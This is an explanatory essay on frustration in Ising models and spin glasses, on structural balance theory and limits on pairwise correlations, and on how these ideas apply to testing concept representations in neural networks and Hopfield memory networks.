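# Frustration from statistical physics as a test for inconsistency in neural network representations

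## What is frustration in statistical physics?

Statistical physics studies how large collections of interacting parts behave, such as how the magnetic moments of many atoms add up to a magnet. A system is *frustrated* when its parts cannot satisfy all of their interactions at once. In *Advanced Statistical Physics*, Cugliandolo (2019) defines a system as frustrated if its state of lowest total energy does not minimize the energy of every individual interaction. Physicists first used the idea to study magnets, and researchers have since measured frustration in social networks, biological networks and artificial neural networks.

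The term dates from the 1970s. Stein (2014), in *Frustration and Fluctuations in Systems with Quenched Disorder*, repeats the story that the physicist Philip Anderson wrote "The name of the game is frustration" on a blackboard during a 1976 lecture. Gérard Toulouse was in the audience and a year later published what became the standard definition. *Magnetic Pyrochlore Oxides* (2009), a review of one family of frustrated magnets, places the event at a summer school in Aspen and quotes the words in a different order, but it too gives Toulouse's 1977 paper on spin glasses as the term's first appearance in print.

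### Spins, couplings and a triangle

The Ising model is the simplest setting in which frustration appears. Its variables are *spins*, each of which takes the value +1 or −1. A pair of spins i and j may have a *coupling*, a number Jᵢⱼ, and the energy of the whole system is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all coupled pairs and counts each pair once. A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins are equal, and a negative coupling lowers it when they are opposite. (Physicists call these ferromagnetic and antiferromagnetic.) An assignment of values *satisfies* a coupling if it gives that pair the lower of its two energies, and *violates* the coupling otherwise. A *ground state* is an assignment with the lowest total energy.

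Two spins can never be in conflict, but three can. Take three spins and set all three couplings to −1, so that every pair ought to differ. If the first spin is +1 and the second is −1, the third has to differ from both, and there is no third value for it to take. With only eight possible assignments, it is easy to list them all:

| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Energy | Violated couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
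| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | all three |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1–2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1–3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2–3 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2–3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1–3 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1–2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | all three |

Six assignments have energy −1 and two have energy +3. None reaches −3, the energy when all three couplings are satisfied. A triangle whose couplings are all +1 does reach −3, and it has two ground states, all spins up and all spins down. The conflict therefore raises the lowest energy from −3 to −1 and triples the number of ground states from two to six.

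The *frustration index* turns this into a number. Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, define it as the smallest share of the total coupling strength that any assignment leaves violated. A satisfied coupling contributes −|J| to the energy and a violated one contributes +|J|, so the index follows directly from the ground-state energy E₀:

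ε = ½ (1 + E₀ / Σ|Jᵢⱼ|)

For the triangle this is ½ (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. At best, one coupling in three stays violated.

The index never exceeds 1/2, so a value of 0.3 is already high. This limit holds because half of all assignments violate any given coupling, so some assignment must violate no more than half of the total strength. A large set of spins in which every pair has coupling −1 comes close to the limit. Some papers also use an unnormalised count. For example, *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features* (2026) defines the index as the fewest couplings whose signs must be reversed to remove all conflict, which is 1 for the triangle.

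### Frustrated loops

Under Toulouse's definition, a closed loop of couplings is frustrated if the product of their signs is −1, so we can spot the conflict without trying any assignments.

A coupling is satisfied when the product Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ is positive. When these products are multiplied together around the whole loop, each spin appears twice, because it belongs to exactly two of the loop's couplings, and cancels out. This leaves only the product of the couplings. If that is negative, an odd number of the products Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ must be negative, so at least one coupling is unsatisfied whatever the spins are.

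Negative couplings therefore do not by themselves imply frustration. On a square grid where every coupling is negative, a chessboard pattern of +1 and −1 satisfies all of them, because every loop on the grid has an even number of steps. But a single negative coupling frustrates a square whose other three couplings are positive. *Frustrated Spin Systems* (Diep, 2024) gives this example alongside the all-negative triangle.

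Relabelling spins can neither remove a frustrated loop nor create one. The labels +1 and −1 are arbitrary, so we can call one spin's "up" state "down". To keep the energies the same, we then have to reverse the signs of all the couplings attached to that spin. This combined operation is a *gauge transformation*. In the all-negative triangle, relabelling spin 1 turns couplings 1–2 and 1–3 positive and leaves 2–3 negative. Cugliandolo lists the new triangle's eight states, which have the same energies as before, six low and two high. Any loop that passes through the relabelled spin uses exactly two of its couplings, so two signs change and the product of the signs around the loop stays the same. Wendin and colleagues note that this holds for every loop in the system.

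The same argument shows that some systems only look frustrated. In the Mattis model, which Cugliandolo also describes, each spin i has a random sign ξᵢ, and the coupling between spins i and j has the sign of ξᵢξⱼ. The couplings are a mix of positive and negative. But each ξ in a loop appears twice in the product of the couplings around it, so no loop is frustrated, and multiplying each spin by its own ξ makes every coupling positive. We can therefore tell very little about frustration from the number of negative couplings alone.

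### The balance theorem

Social psychologists described systems without frustrated loops two decades before Toulouse. Fritz Heider had proposed that people find certain patterns of liking and disliking uncomfortable, such as disliking something that a friend likes. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, restated his idea for networks of any size. They called a network of positive and negative relations *balanced* if every closed loop has an even number of negative relations. They proved that a network is balanced exactly when its members split into two camps, one of which may be empty, with only positive relations inside each camp and only negative relations between them.

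For spins, the camps are the +1s and the −1s of a configuration that satisfies every coupling. To find such a configuration, a computer can set any one spin to +1 and move outward along the couplings, copying the value across each positive coupling and reversing it across each negative one. This fails only if two routes to the same spin give it different values, in which case the two routes together contain a frustrated loop. A computer can therefore quickly determine whether a system has any frustration, even with millions of couplings.

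Cartwright and Harary also distinguished "does not like" from "dislikes", which matters when applying the theorem outside physics. The first is the absence of a relation and should get no coupling; only the second is a negative coupling. They reanalysed an experiment by the psychologist Jordan, in which subjects rated the unpleasantness of 64 imagined situations. Jordan had coded "has no sort of bond with" as a negative relation. Under his coding, the balanced situations had a mean unpleasantness of 46 and the unbalanced ones 57. When Cartwright and Harary treated the missing bonds as missing, more than half of the situations no longer contained a closed loop of relations, so the theory did not apply to them. Among the rest, the gap widened to 39 against 66. About half of the loops that Jordan had classed as conflicts were products of his coding.

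### Measuring frustration is hard

Checking whether a system is frustrated is quick, but measuring how much frustration it has requires finding a ground state, which is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the computational complexity of ising spin glass models* (1982) showed that a polynomial algorithm exists for flat, two-dimensional grids without a magnetic field, but that the problem is NP-hard in three dimensions, or in two with a magnetic field. *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks* (2017) adds that for general networks, even approximating the frustration index to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

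In practice, exact methods can now handle networks with thousands of couplings, but larger ones require heuristics. Wendin and colleagues use a greedy heuristic that repeatedly flips a spin whose couplings are, on balance, violated, until no such spin remains. Each flip lowers the energy, so the procedure must stop, but it may stop before reaching the true ground state. The result is an upper bound on the frustration index, so the accuracy of a comparison between two networks depends on how close the heuristic gets to the ground state of each.

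### What disorder adds

Much of the physics that later writers borrowed for neural networks is about *spin glasses*. Sherrington, in *Spin Glasses*, names frustration as one of the two ingredients they need. The other is *quenched disorder*, meaning randomness in the couplings that stays fixed while the spins change.

The original spin glasses were metal alloys, such as copper with a little manganese dissolved in it. The manganese atoms sit at random places, and the coupling between two of them alternates between positive and negative as the distance between them grows. Because the atoms don't move, the couplings are fixed and only the magnetic moments can turn. Edwards and Anderson (1975), in *Theory of spin glasses*, proposed ignoring the chemistry and keeping only the random, conflicting couplings. In its usual form, the Edwards–Anderson model has Ising spins on a grid, with a random coupling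 between each pair of neighbours. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model couples every spin to every other, which makes it less like a real material but much easier to analyse.

A system of this kind has many low-energy states, and they can be far apart. To get from one to another by flipping a few spins at a time, the system has to pass through configurations of higher energy. Physicists picture the energy as a landscape over all possible configurations, with valleys separated by barriers. At low temperature, random thermal motion rarely carries the system over a high barrier, so it relaxes very slowly and its state depends on its history. Sherrington describes how this shows up in experiments: an alloy cooled in a weak magnetic field responds to that field more strongly than it does if the field is switched on after cooling. The material and the field are the same in both cases, so the sample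 must have ended up in different valleys. Edwards and Anderson had mentioned these mutually inaccessible minima in their paper but set them aside as irrelevant to their argument.

They were after a way to tell a frozen spin glass from an ordinary disordered magnet. Averaging the spins does not help, because in both cases the average is zero. Their solution was to look at the same spin twice, a long time apart. If it still tends to point the same way, the system has frozen, even though the overall pattern looks random. Physicists now use a general version of this comparison, the *overlap* between two configurations a and b of the same N spins:

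q = (1/N) Σ sᵢᵃ sᵢᵇ

The overlap is 1 for identical configurations, −1 for exact opposites, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Overlaps also run through the mathematics. To predict how a typical sample behaves, one has to average the logarithm of a quantity Z, the partition function, over all possible draws of the random couplings. (Z is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all configurations, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.) Averaging a logarithm is hard, and averaging a whole-number power Zⁿ is much easier. The *replica method* rests on the identity

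ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

For positive integer n, Zⁿ describes n copies, or *replicas*, of the system with identical couplings. Averaging over the couplings makes the copies dependent on one another, and the result depends on their overlaps. One then extends the formula from positive integers to n = 0, a step with no obvious justification.

The first solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. As Diep recounts, it gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of a number of states. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi resolved this by letting different pairs of replicas have different overlaps, which corresponds to a system with many distinct low-temperature states, some similar and some not. In 2014, Stein listed whether three-dimensional grids behave like this among the basic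 open questions about spin glasses.

### Frustration without disorder

A frustrated system need not be a glass. The all-negative triangle is frustrated, but no energy barriers separate its six ground states. Flipping the second spin of (+1, +1, −1) gives (+1, −1, −1), which is another ground state. Further single flips lead through the other four and back to the start, while the energy stays at −1.

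The same thing happens on a large scale in a plane tiled with triangles, with a spin at every corner and every coupling equal to −1. This *triangular antiferromagnet* has no disorder, but it is about as frustrated as a magnet with couplings between neighbours can be, because every triangle keeps one violated coupling, giving an index of 1/3. In some ground states, a third of the spins sit at the centres of hexagons whose corners alternate between +1 and −1. Each of these spins has three neighbours at +1 and three at −1, so it can flip without changing the energy. There are therefore at least 2^(N/3) ground states for N spins. Gregory Wannier's exact solution from 1950, as Cugliandolo reports, gives an entropy of 0.323 per spin in units of k, which comes to about 10¹⁴ ground states for 100 spins. The system never freezes into any of them and stays magnetically disordered at every temperature.

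A system can also be disordered without being frustrated, as in the Mattis model or a magnet whose couplings are all positive but vary randomly in strength. Finding frustrated loops in a neural network does not by itself imply barriers, slow relaxation or anything else from the theory of spin glasses.

Toulouse's loop test also requires two-valued variables with signed relations between pairs. Spins that can point in any direction in a plane, for instance, settle at 120 degrees to each other on the triangle, which spreads the conflict evenly over the three couplings. Stein objects that the loop test is hard to extend to systems without spins, and he prefers a definition that Anderson published in 1978. In Anderson's definition, two blocks of the same material relax separately and are then brought together, and frustration is judged by how much the energy across the contact surface varies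 from trial to trial. The typical variation grows in proportion to the contact area if the material is not frustrated, and more slowly if it is, by Anderson's estimate as the square root of the area. This definition works for ordinary glass as well as for magnets, but it does not identify particular conflicts, so the loop test is more attractive for finding which parts of a system conflict.

### From spins to concepts

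We have to specify what the spins are and where the couplings come from before we can look for frustrated loops in a neural network. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, offers several candidates.

As a neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. This list is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer, and one can treat it as a point, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a wheel in the picture". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

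A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore encode more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This works as long as few features are active at once, but it causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. The overlaps between directions can be positive or negative, so they are one possible source of couplings.

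Superposition also makes features hard to find, since no single number in the representation corresponds to a single feature. Researchers train a second, smaller model, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often with many thousands of entries. A person or another model then guesses what an entry stands for from the inputs on which it is active.

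A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) avoids the guessing by fixing the concepts in advance. It first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. A CBM that identifies birds might first predict the colour of the wings and the shape of the bill, then predict the species from those.

We can treat each concept as a spin, +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the relation between two concepts as a coupling. Suppose a CBM sorts e-mail using the concepts "urgent", "personal" and "can wait". It has learned that "urgent" goes with "personal", "personal" goes with "can wait", and "urgent" and "can wait" are opposed. The signs are plus, plus and minus, so the loop is frustrated. Replacing "can wait" with its negation would change two of the signs and the loop would still be frustrated, so the result does not depend on which of the two wordings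 we choose. If the three relations are strict rules, no e-mail can obey them all, and the model has learned something inconsistent. If they are only tendencies across a whole mailbox, all three can be true together, and nothing is wrong with the model. This leaves the questions of whether a network's concepts could have relations that cannot all hold, and whether an outside observer could tell that case from the harmless one.

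## When can pairwise relations among concepts not all hold?

Three concepts that each oppose the other two form the all-negative triangle of the previous section. Whether they contradict one another depends on whether we treat a concept as a statement that is true or false of a single input, a direction in activation space, or a yes-or-no label whose values we average over many inputs. All three cases have the same signs and the same frustrated loop, but different limits on the relations that can hold together.

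### Truth values

Suppose that each of three concepts is a spin, and that each negative relation between two of them is a strict rule that their values must differ on every input. As with the all-negative triangle of spins, no assignment obeys all three rules, so they are logically unsatisfiable.

Most negative relations between concepts are weaker than "must differ". For example, "cat", "dog" and "horse" might be labels for the single animal in a photograph. No two can be present together, but two can be absent together, so a photograph of a cat (+1, −1, −1) breaks no rule. The Ising energy still counts the absent pair as a violation, because its spins are equal. An Ising model with only negative couplings is therefore frustrated for any three mutually exclusive categories, even though the categories are consistent. Adding a *field*, a term that favours one value of a single spin, can repair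 the model so that absence carries no penalty. But the loop test depends only on the couplings, so it gives the same result with or without the field.

### Directions

The natural relation between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Three directions cannot all be opposite to each other, but each can make an obtuse angle with the other two. The lowest cosine that all three pairs can share is −1/2, which occurs when the directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other.

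Extra dimensions do not help. To see why, add three vectors of length 1 and square the length of the sum:

|v₁ + v₂ + v₃|² = 3 + 2(c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃)

Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine between vectors i and j. A squared length is never negative, so the three cosines add up to at least −3/2. If we replace the spins in the energy formula with these vectors and set every coupling to −1, the energy equals this sum. The lowest possible energy is therefore −3/2 for vectors, compared with −1 for ±1 spins.

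The same argument gives the general condition. The *Gram matrix* of a set of vectors is the table of inner products between all pairs. Any weighted sum of the vectors has a squared length of at least zero, and a matrix with this property is called *positive semidefinite*. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal is the Gram matrix of some set of unit vectors. For three vectors with equal pairwise cosines, this allows any cosine from −1/2 to 1, the range that *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) states for equal correlations. For n vectors the lower limit is −1/(n − 1), so a thousand vectors can all have the same negative cosine with one another, but it can be no lower than about −0.001.

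### Averages over a dataset

Now let each concept be +1 or −1 on every input, and let the relation between two concepts be the average of their product over a dataset. For three concepts with values s₁, s₂ and s₃ on an input, the sum s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃ is 3 if all three values agree and −1 if one differs from the other two. The average of this sum over the dataset is therefore at least −1, so if the three relations are equal, each is at least −1/3.

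A dataset reaches this limit if it contains the triangle's six ground states equally often. Each pair agrees in two of the six states and differs in four, which gives an average of −1/3.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved the complete condition for variables that take each value half the time. Three average products are possible exactly when

−1 ≤ c₁₂ + c₂₃ + c₁₃ ≤ 1 + 2 min(c₁₂, c₂₃, c₁₃)

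The right-hand inequality follows from the left-hand one. Reversing the sign of one variable throughout, which is a gauge transformation, turns the lower bound on the sum into one of the three upper bounds that the minimum combines. Each of the four frustrated sign patterns on a triangle has its own inequality, and the −1/3 limit comes from the inequality for the all-negative pattern.

Three values show how the limits for vectors and for averages come apart:

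| Value for every pair | Angle between vectors | Squared length of the vectors' sum | Possible for vectors? | Sum of the three averages | Possible for ±1 variables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 104.5° | 1.5 | yes | −0.75 | yes |
| −0.4 | 113.6° | 0.6 | yes | −1.2 | no |
| −0.6 | 126.9° | −0.6 | no | −1.8 | no |

A dataset of 32 inputs has a correlation of −0.25 between each pair of concepts if it contains five copies of each of the six mixed assignments, one input with all three concepts present and one with none. Three vectors in ordinary space can have pairwise cosines of −0.4, but no dataset of evenly split binary labels can have pairwise correlations of −0.4. Huber and Marić (2017), in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*, use a matrix with this value as their example of a valid correlation matrix that fair binary variables cannot have. At −0.6, no three vectors work either,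 because the angles between them would have to add up to more than 360 degrees.

All three rows have the same frustrated signs. They also have the same frustration index, 1/3, because the index divides by the total coupling strength. So neither the loop test nor the index distinguishes the possible cases from the impossible ones.

The two limits are closely related. If a random plane through the origin divides the space, each vector can be labeled +1 or −1 according to its side. The plane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the average product of their labels is 1 − 2θ/π, or (2/π) arcsin c, where c = cos θ. At 120 degrees, the average is −1/3. *On the Relationship between Convex Bodies Related to Correlation Experiments* cites a theorem by Laurent which implies that, for a triangle, three cosines are possible for vectors if and only if the converted values are possible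 averages for fair ±1 variables. With four or more concepts, all related to each other, the cosines of real vectors still convert to possible averages, but possible averages may not convert back to cosines that vectors can have. Cosines of −0.4, which no binary labels could match directly, convert to averages of about −0.26.

### Which correlation?

Most researchers would report the Pearson correlation instead of the average product. The correlation subtracts each variable's mean and then rescales. The two agree if every concept is present on exactly half of the inputs, but can differ a lot otherwise.

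In the example of cats, dogs and horses, if each animal appears in a third of the photographs, the average product for each pair is −1/3, the lowest it can be, while the Pearson correlation is −1/2. Pearson correlations obey the vector limit because each one is the cosine between two columns of data after centring. Applying the −1/3 limit to them would wrongly rule out these ordinary labels.

Rare concepts cause a different problem. Huber and Marić note that two binary variables, each present with probability p ≤ 1/2, cannot have a correlation below −p/(1 − p). For two features that are each active on 1% of inputs, that bound is about −0.01. Two such features could therefore never occur together and still be almost uncorrelated. If presence is coded as +1 and absence as −1, their average product would be +0.96, because both are absent on 98% of inputs. The choice of measure can therefore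 change the sign of a coupling, and with it the sign of every loop through that coupling. This matters for anyone who builds an Ising model from sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most inputs.

### The general conditions

For any number of concepts, the vector condition is easy to check by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines. If this eigenvalue is not negative, vectors with those cosines exist. The set of all matrices that meet this condition is called the *elliptope*.

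The set of possible correlations for fair ±1 variables is smaller, and has flat faces and sharp corners. Each assignment of values to n variables produces one pattern of pairwise products, all +1 or −1. Reversing every value leaves the products unchanged, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct patterns. Huber and Marić proved that the possible correlations are exactly the weighted averages of these patterns. Up to a change of scale, they form the *cut polytope*, a shape already well known in optimisation. Checking whether given correlations are possible is therefore a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with one unknown weight per pattern. Fifteen variables took about eight seconds on an ordinary processor, but each added variable doubles the number of unknowns.

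A much faster general method is unlikely. In *Correlation polytopes*, Pitowsky (1991) studied a close relative of the cut polytope, which also includes the frequency of each single event. He proved that deciding whether a set of frequencies lies inside this polytope is NP-complete, and so about as hard as finding a ground state. He also pointed out that finding the lowest energy of an Ising system is the same problem as minimising a linear function over the polytope.

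The average energy over a dataset can't be lower than the energy of the best single assignment. So if a set of pairwise rules has a frustration index of 1/3, every dataset violates at least a third of the rules' total strength on average.

In the nineteenth century, long before work on spin glasses, George Boole asked what numerical limits the logical relations between events place on their frequencies. He called these limits "conditions of possible experience". Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, derives the simplest kind. If m statements cannot all be true together, at least one is false in every case, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and their probabilities of being true add up to at most m − 1. For the triangle, the statements are "1 and 2 differ", "2 and 3 differ" and "1 and 3 differ". They cannot all be true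 for a single input, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. If the three probabilities are equal, each is at most 2/3, and the average product for each pair is therefore at least −1/3. Abramsky reports that all the inequalities in this family can be derived in the same way if we also allow sets of statements of which at most K can be true together.

### Measured relations are always satisfied

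Suppose a researcher measures three directions from a sparse autoencoder and finds that every pair has a cosine of −0.1. The loop is frustrated, but the three relations all hold together, because the researcher measured them on three actual vectors. Correlations computed on one dataset with no missing values must also be compatible, because that dataset has all of them.

Frustration in such a case means only that no assignment of a single ±1 value to each concept matches all the signs. A summary that sorts the concepts into two camps would therefore lose some information, but this doesn't show that the model holds conflicting relations.

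Strong relations do rule out frustration. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, applies a formula from spherical trigonometry to three directions:

cos c = cos a cos b + sin a sin b cos γ

Here a, b and c are the three angles between the directions, and γ is the angle at which the arcs a and b meet. If two cosines are both 0.9, the third is at least 0.62. If they are both 0.6, the third can be as low as −0.28, so the triple can be frustrated. According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1, so two correlations of 0.7 are slightly too weak to determine it.

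Most cosines between features in a large network are much smaller than that, and frustrated triples are common when cosines are small. If two directions are at an angle θ and a third is drawn at random, the plane perpendicular to the third separates the first two with probability θ/π. The third direction's cosines with the first two then have opposite signs, which frustrates the triple if θ is below 90 degrees. If θ is above 90 degrees, the first two have a negative cosine, so the triple is frustrated when the plane does not separate them, which has probability 1 − θ/π. Both probabilities approach 1/2 as θ approaches a right angle.

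In a plane, averaging over θ gives a probability of 1/4 that a random triple is frustrated. The probability rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, in three dimensions and to 0.49 in a thousand dimensions, where almost all pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular. A thousand random directions in that space represent nothing, yet about 82 million of their 166 million triples are frustrated.

A raw count should therefore be compared with a *null model*, a randomised version of the object that shows what score chance alone would give. In *Structural balance in complex networks*, Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) review decades of work on signed networks and conclude that whether a system appears balanced depends on both the measure and the null model. For example, the network of alliances and conflicts between states does not move steadily towards balance over time, but it is closer to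 balance than copies with shuffled signs.

Frustrated signs among measured correlations may still be informative about something other than contradiction. The review describes a study of brain activity in which balanced triples of regions stayed the same for longer than unbalanced ones. It also describes a network of US stocks that suddenly lost balance during market stress. In both cases the sign product is a summary statistic, and its usefulness depends on whether it predicts anything.

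### Where contradictions can come from

For a contradiction, the relations must come from somewhere other than one set of vectors or one complete dataset. The simplest way for this to happen is to measure each pair separately. De Raedt, Hess and Michielsen (2009), in *Extended Boole-Bell inequalities applicable to quantum theory*, set out the arithmetic. If every record contains all three ±1 values, the averages for the three pairs must obey Boole's inequalities, whatever process produced the records. If one instead collects three separate sets of pairs, the inequalities no longer follow and the data may violate them. (The paper's wider argument, that this disposes of the usual puzzles about quantum theory, is a minority view. The arithmetic does not depend on it.)

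If we measure the relation between concepts A and B on news articles, B and C on computer code, and A and C on conversations, all three averages could be −1. Each average correctly describes its own dataset. They contradict each other only if we assume that all three describe a single population, so we should drop that assumption.

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a parable by the mathematician Ernst Specker that has the same structure. A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which of them contain a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted to be both full or both empty, and with three boxes there is always such a pair. A suitor who guesses at random should be right a quarter of the time, but every suitor finds one full box and one empty one. No fixed contents could produce this, since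 at least two of the three boxes would have to match. The story avoids contradiction because nobody can open all three boxes together, so what a box contains can depend on which other box the suitor opens with it. Abramsky describes such data as locally consistent but globally inconsistent.

One could set up the same situation with a language model by asking about two concepts at a time, using a separate conversation for each pair. If the two answers in each conversation always differed, the model's answer about one concept would have to depend on which other concept is in the prompt. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (Shavit, 2026) proposes a similar test for human perception and judgment, though nobody has run it yet. The paper gives a formula for the share of responses that no single set of assignments can reproduce. For a triangle with equal averages c, the share is −(1 + 3c)/2, or zero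 if that is negative. It is zero at −0.25, 10% at −0.4 and 40% at −0.6, so unlike the loop test it separates the three rows of the table above. The formula applies directly only if each variable has the same average in both of its contexts. Human judgments usually violate this condition, so the test needs a correction.

Longer loops need stronger relations to produce a contradiction. For an odd loop of n variables with equal negative averages between neighbours, Shavit gives −(n − 2)/n as the most negative average possible, which is −0.6 for five variables and −0.98 for a hundred and one. So a long frustrated loop is weak evidence of conflict unless its relations are nearly strict.

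A person who specifies a system can also write down relations that nothing satisfies. If a training objective requires three feature directions to have pairwise cosines of −0.6, no network of any size can meet it. Three directions can meet a requirement of −0.4, but three evenly split binary concepts cannot. These limits are useful for checking specified relations, because no existing object guarantees that they can all hold. One can also look for such conflicts with sheaves, which are mathematical structures for checking whether local data fit together, or by finding cycles in stated preferences.

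### Expectations about attitudes

Heider's 1946 theory, the oldest use of sign triangles, is another example. Cartwright and Harary later generalised it. The relations in this theory are expectations. Someone who likes a friend expects to share the friend's attitude to a third person or thing.

An unbalanced triangle of attitudes is logically possible, since two friends can disagree about a film and stay friends. Heider claimed that people find such a triangle uncomfortable. They may respond by changing a relation, but Vaccario and colleagues stress that this has no counterpart in a spin glass, whose couplings are fixed. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis relaxed the sign rule by allowing more than two camps. Three mutual enemies then count as balanced, since each can form a camp of one, just as the cats, dogs and horses can all differ if there are three values for them to take.

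According to Vaccario and colleagues, the evidence for the psychological claim is strongest for the stability of individual triangles and weakest for balance across whole networks. However, repeated surveys in classrooms and religious communities found clear tendencies towards balance, along with splits into factions.

Some researchers have since extended the rule from attitudes to concepts and beliefs. In one study that the review describes, Dalege and van der Does surveyed people repeatedly about vaccination and genetically modified food, and connected two beliefs by their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for the other beliefs. The review suggests interpreting balance in such a network as the coherence of the belief system. This interpretation needs further justification, because the links describe how answers vary together in the survey data, not what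 any one person thinks the beliefs imply about each other. Partial correlations can form a frustrated triangle even if every respondent is perfectly consistent. The same problem arises when interpretability researchers compute correlations between a model's concepts, so anyone who proposes to treat a frustrated triple as a sign of a missing concept has to say which of its relations are expected and which are measured.

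## What did spin-glass theory explain about networks that store memories?

The first neural networks that physicists analysed as spin glasses were models of memory. In these models the spins are neurons, and the stored memories determine the couplings. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. In Hopfield's example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier.

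Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that other researchers had built associative networks before Hopfield. His contribution was to treat recall as a physical system moving to lower energy, which let physicists apply what they knew about spin glasses. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each either firing (+1) or silent (−1), with a coupling between every pair. A memory is a pattern of N such values. To store p patterns, one sets the couplings by a formula:

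Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢᵃ ξⱼᵃ

Here ξᵢᵃ is the value of neuron i in pattern a, and the sum runs over the patterns. Each pattern adds a positive term to the coupling between two neurons if they have the same value in that pattern, and a negative term otherwise. These couplings are called *Hebbian*, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connections between neurons.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue, such as a damaged copy of the pattern. The neurons then update one at a time. Each adds up its input from the others, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, and becomes +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. This continues until no neuron changes. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 neurons stored 18 random patterns and fully restored one of them after he had flipped 28% of its values.

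Each flip lowers the energy. The energy terms that involve neuron i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. A neuron flips only if its value and its input have opposite signs, so the flip changes these terms from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|. Recall is therefore the same procedure as the greedy heuristic that Wendin and colleagues use to estimate the frustration index. The procedure always stops, but it may not reach a ground state.

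The proof requires Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, so that the same coupling appears in both neurons' inputs. It also requires the neurons to update one at a time. If two neurons with a negative coupling both start at +1 and update simultaneously, they both flip to −1, then back to +1, and repeat this forever.

### When do stored patterns conflict?

A network with one stored pattern is a Mattis model, so it has no frustrated loop. The pattern and its mirror image, in which every value is reversed, both satisfy every coupling. They are the only minima, so the network settles into one of them even from a nonsensical cue.

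Two patterns do not conflict either. We can sort the neurons into those on which the patterns agree and those on which they differ. Between a neuron in one group and a neuron in the other, the two patterns' contributions to the coupling cancel. The network therefore splits into two blocks without frustration. Each block has two ground states, and the four combinations are the two patterns and their mirror images.

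Conflict can begin with three patterns. The smallest example uses three neurons (leaving out the factor 1/N):

| Stored pattern | Vote on coupling 1–2 | Vote on coupling 1–3 | Vote on coupling 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−, +, +) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| (+, −, +) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (+, +, −) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Coupling | −1 | −1 | −1 |

This is the all-negative triangle, so every state violates at least one coupling. The three patterns and their mirror images are the six states with the lowest energy. But the network can't store them as distinct memories, because no energy barriers separate these states. Flipping the first neuron of (+, +, −), for example, leaves the energy unchanged and turns the third pattern into the mirror image of the second.

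The same triangle appears inside large networks. Suppose we store three random patterns in N neurons. All three patterns agree on about a quarter of the neurons. The rest fall into three groups of about N/4 neurons each, according to which pattern differs from the other two. We can relabel the neurons' states (a gauge transformation) so that the majority value is always +1. Any two neurons in the same group then have a coupling of 3/N. The unanimous group has couplings of +1/N with the other three groups, and those three have couplings of −1/N with one another, so they form an all-negative triangle.

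In this larger network, the strong couplings inside each group stabilize the patterns. Each pattern is a ground state and violates a sixth of the total coupling strength. Other states are also stable, including the one in which every neuron takes its majority value across the three patterns. This *mixture state* matches each pattern on three quarters of the neurons (an overlap of 1/2) and violates a quarter of the coupling strength. Its energy is −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a pattern. The mixture state is not one of the stored patterns, but a network that starts near it will settle into it.

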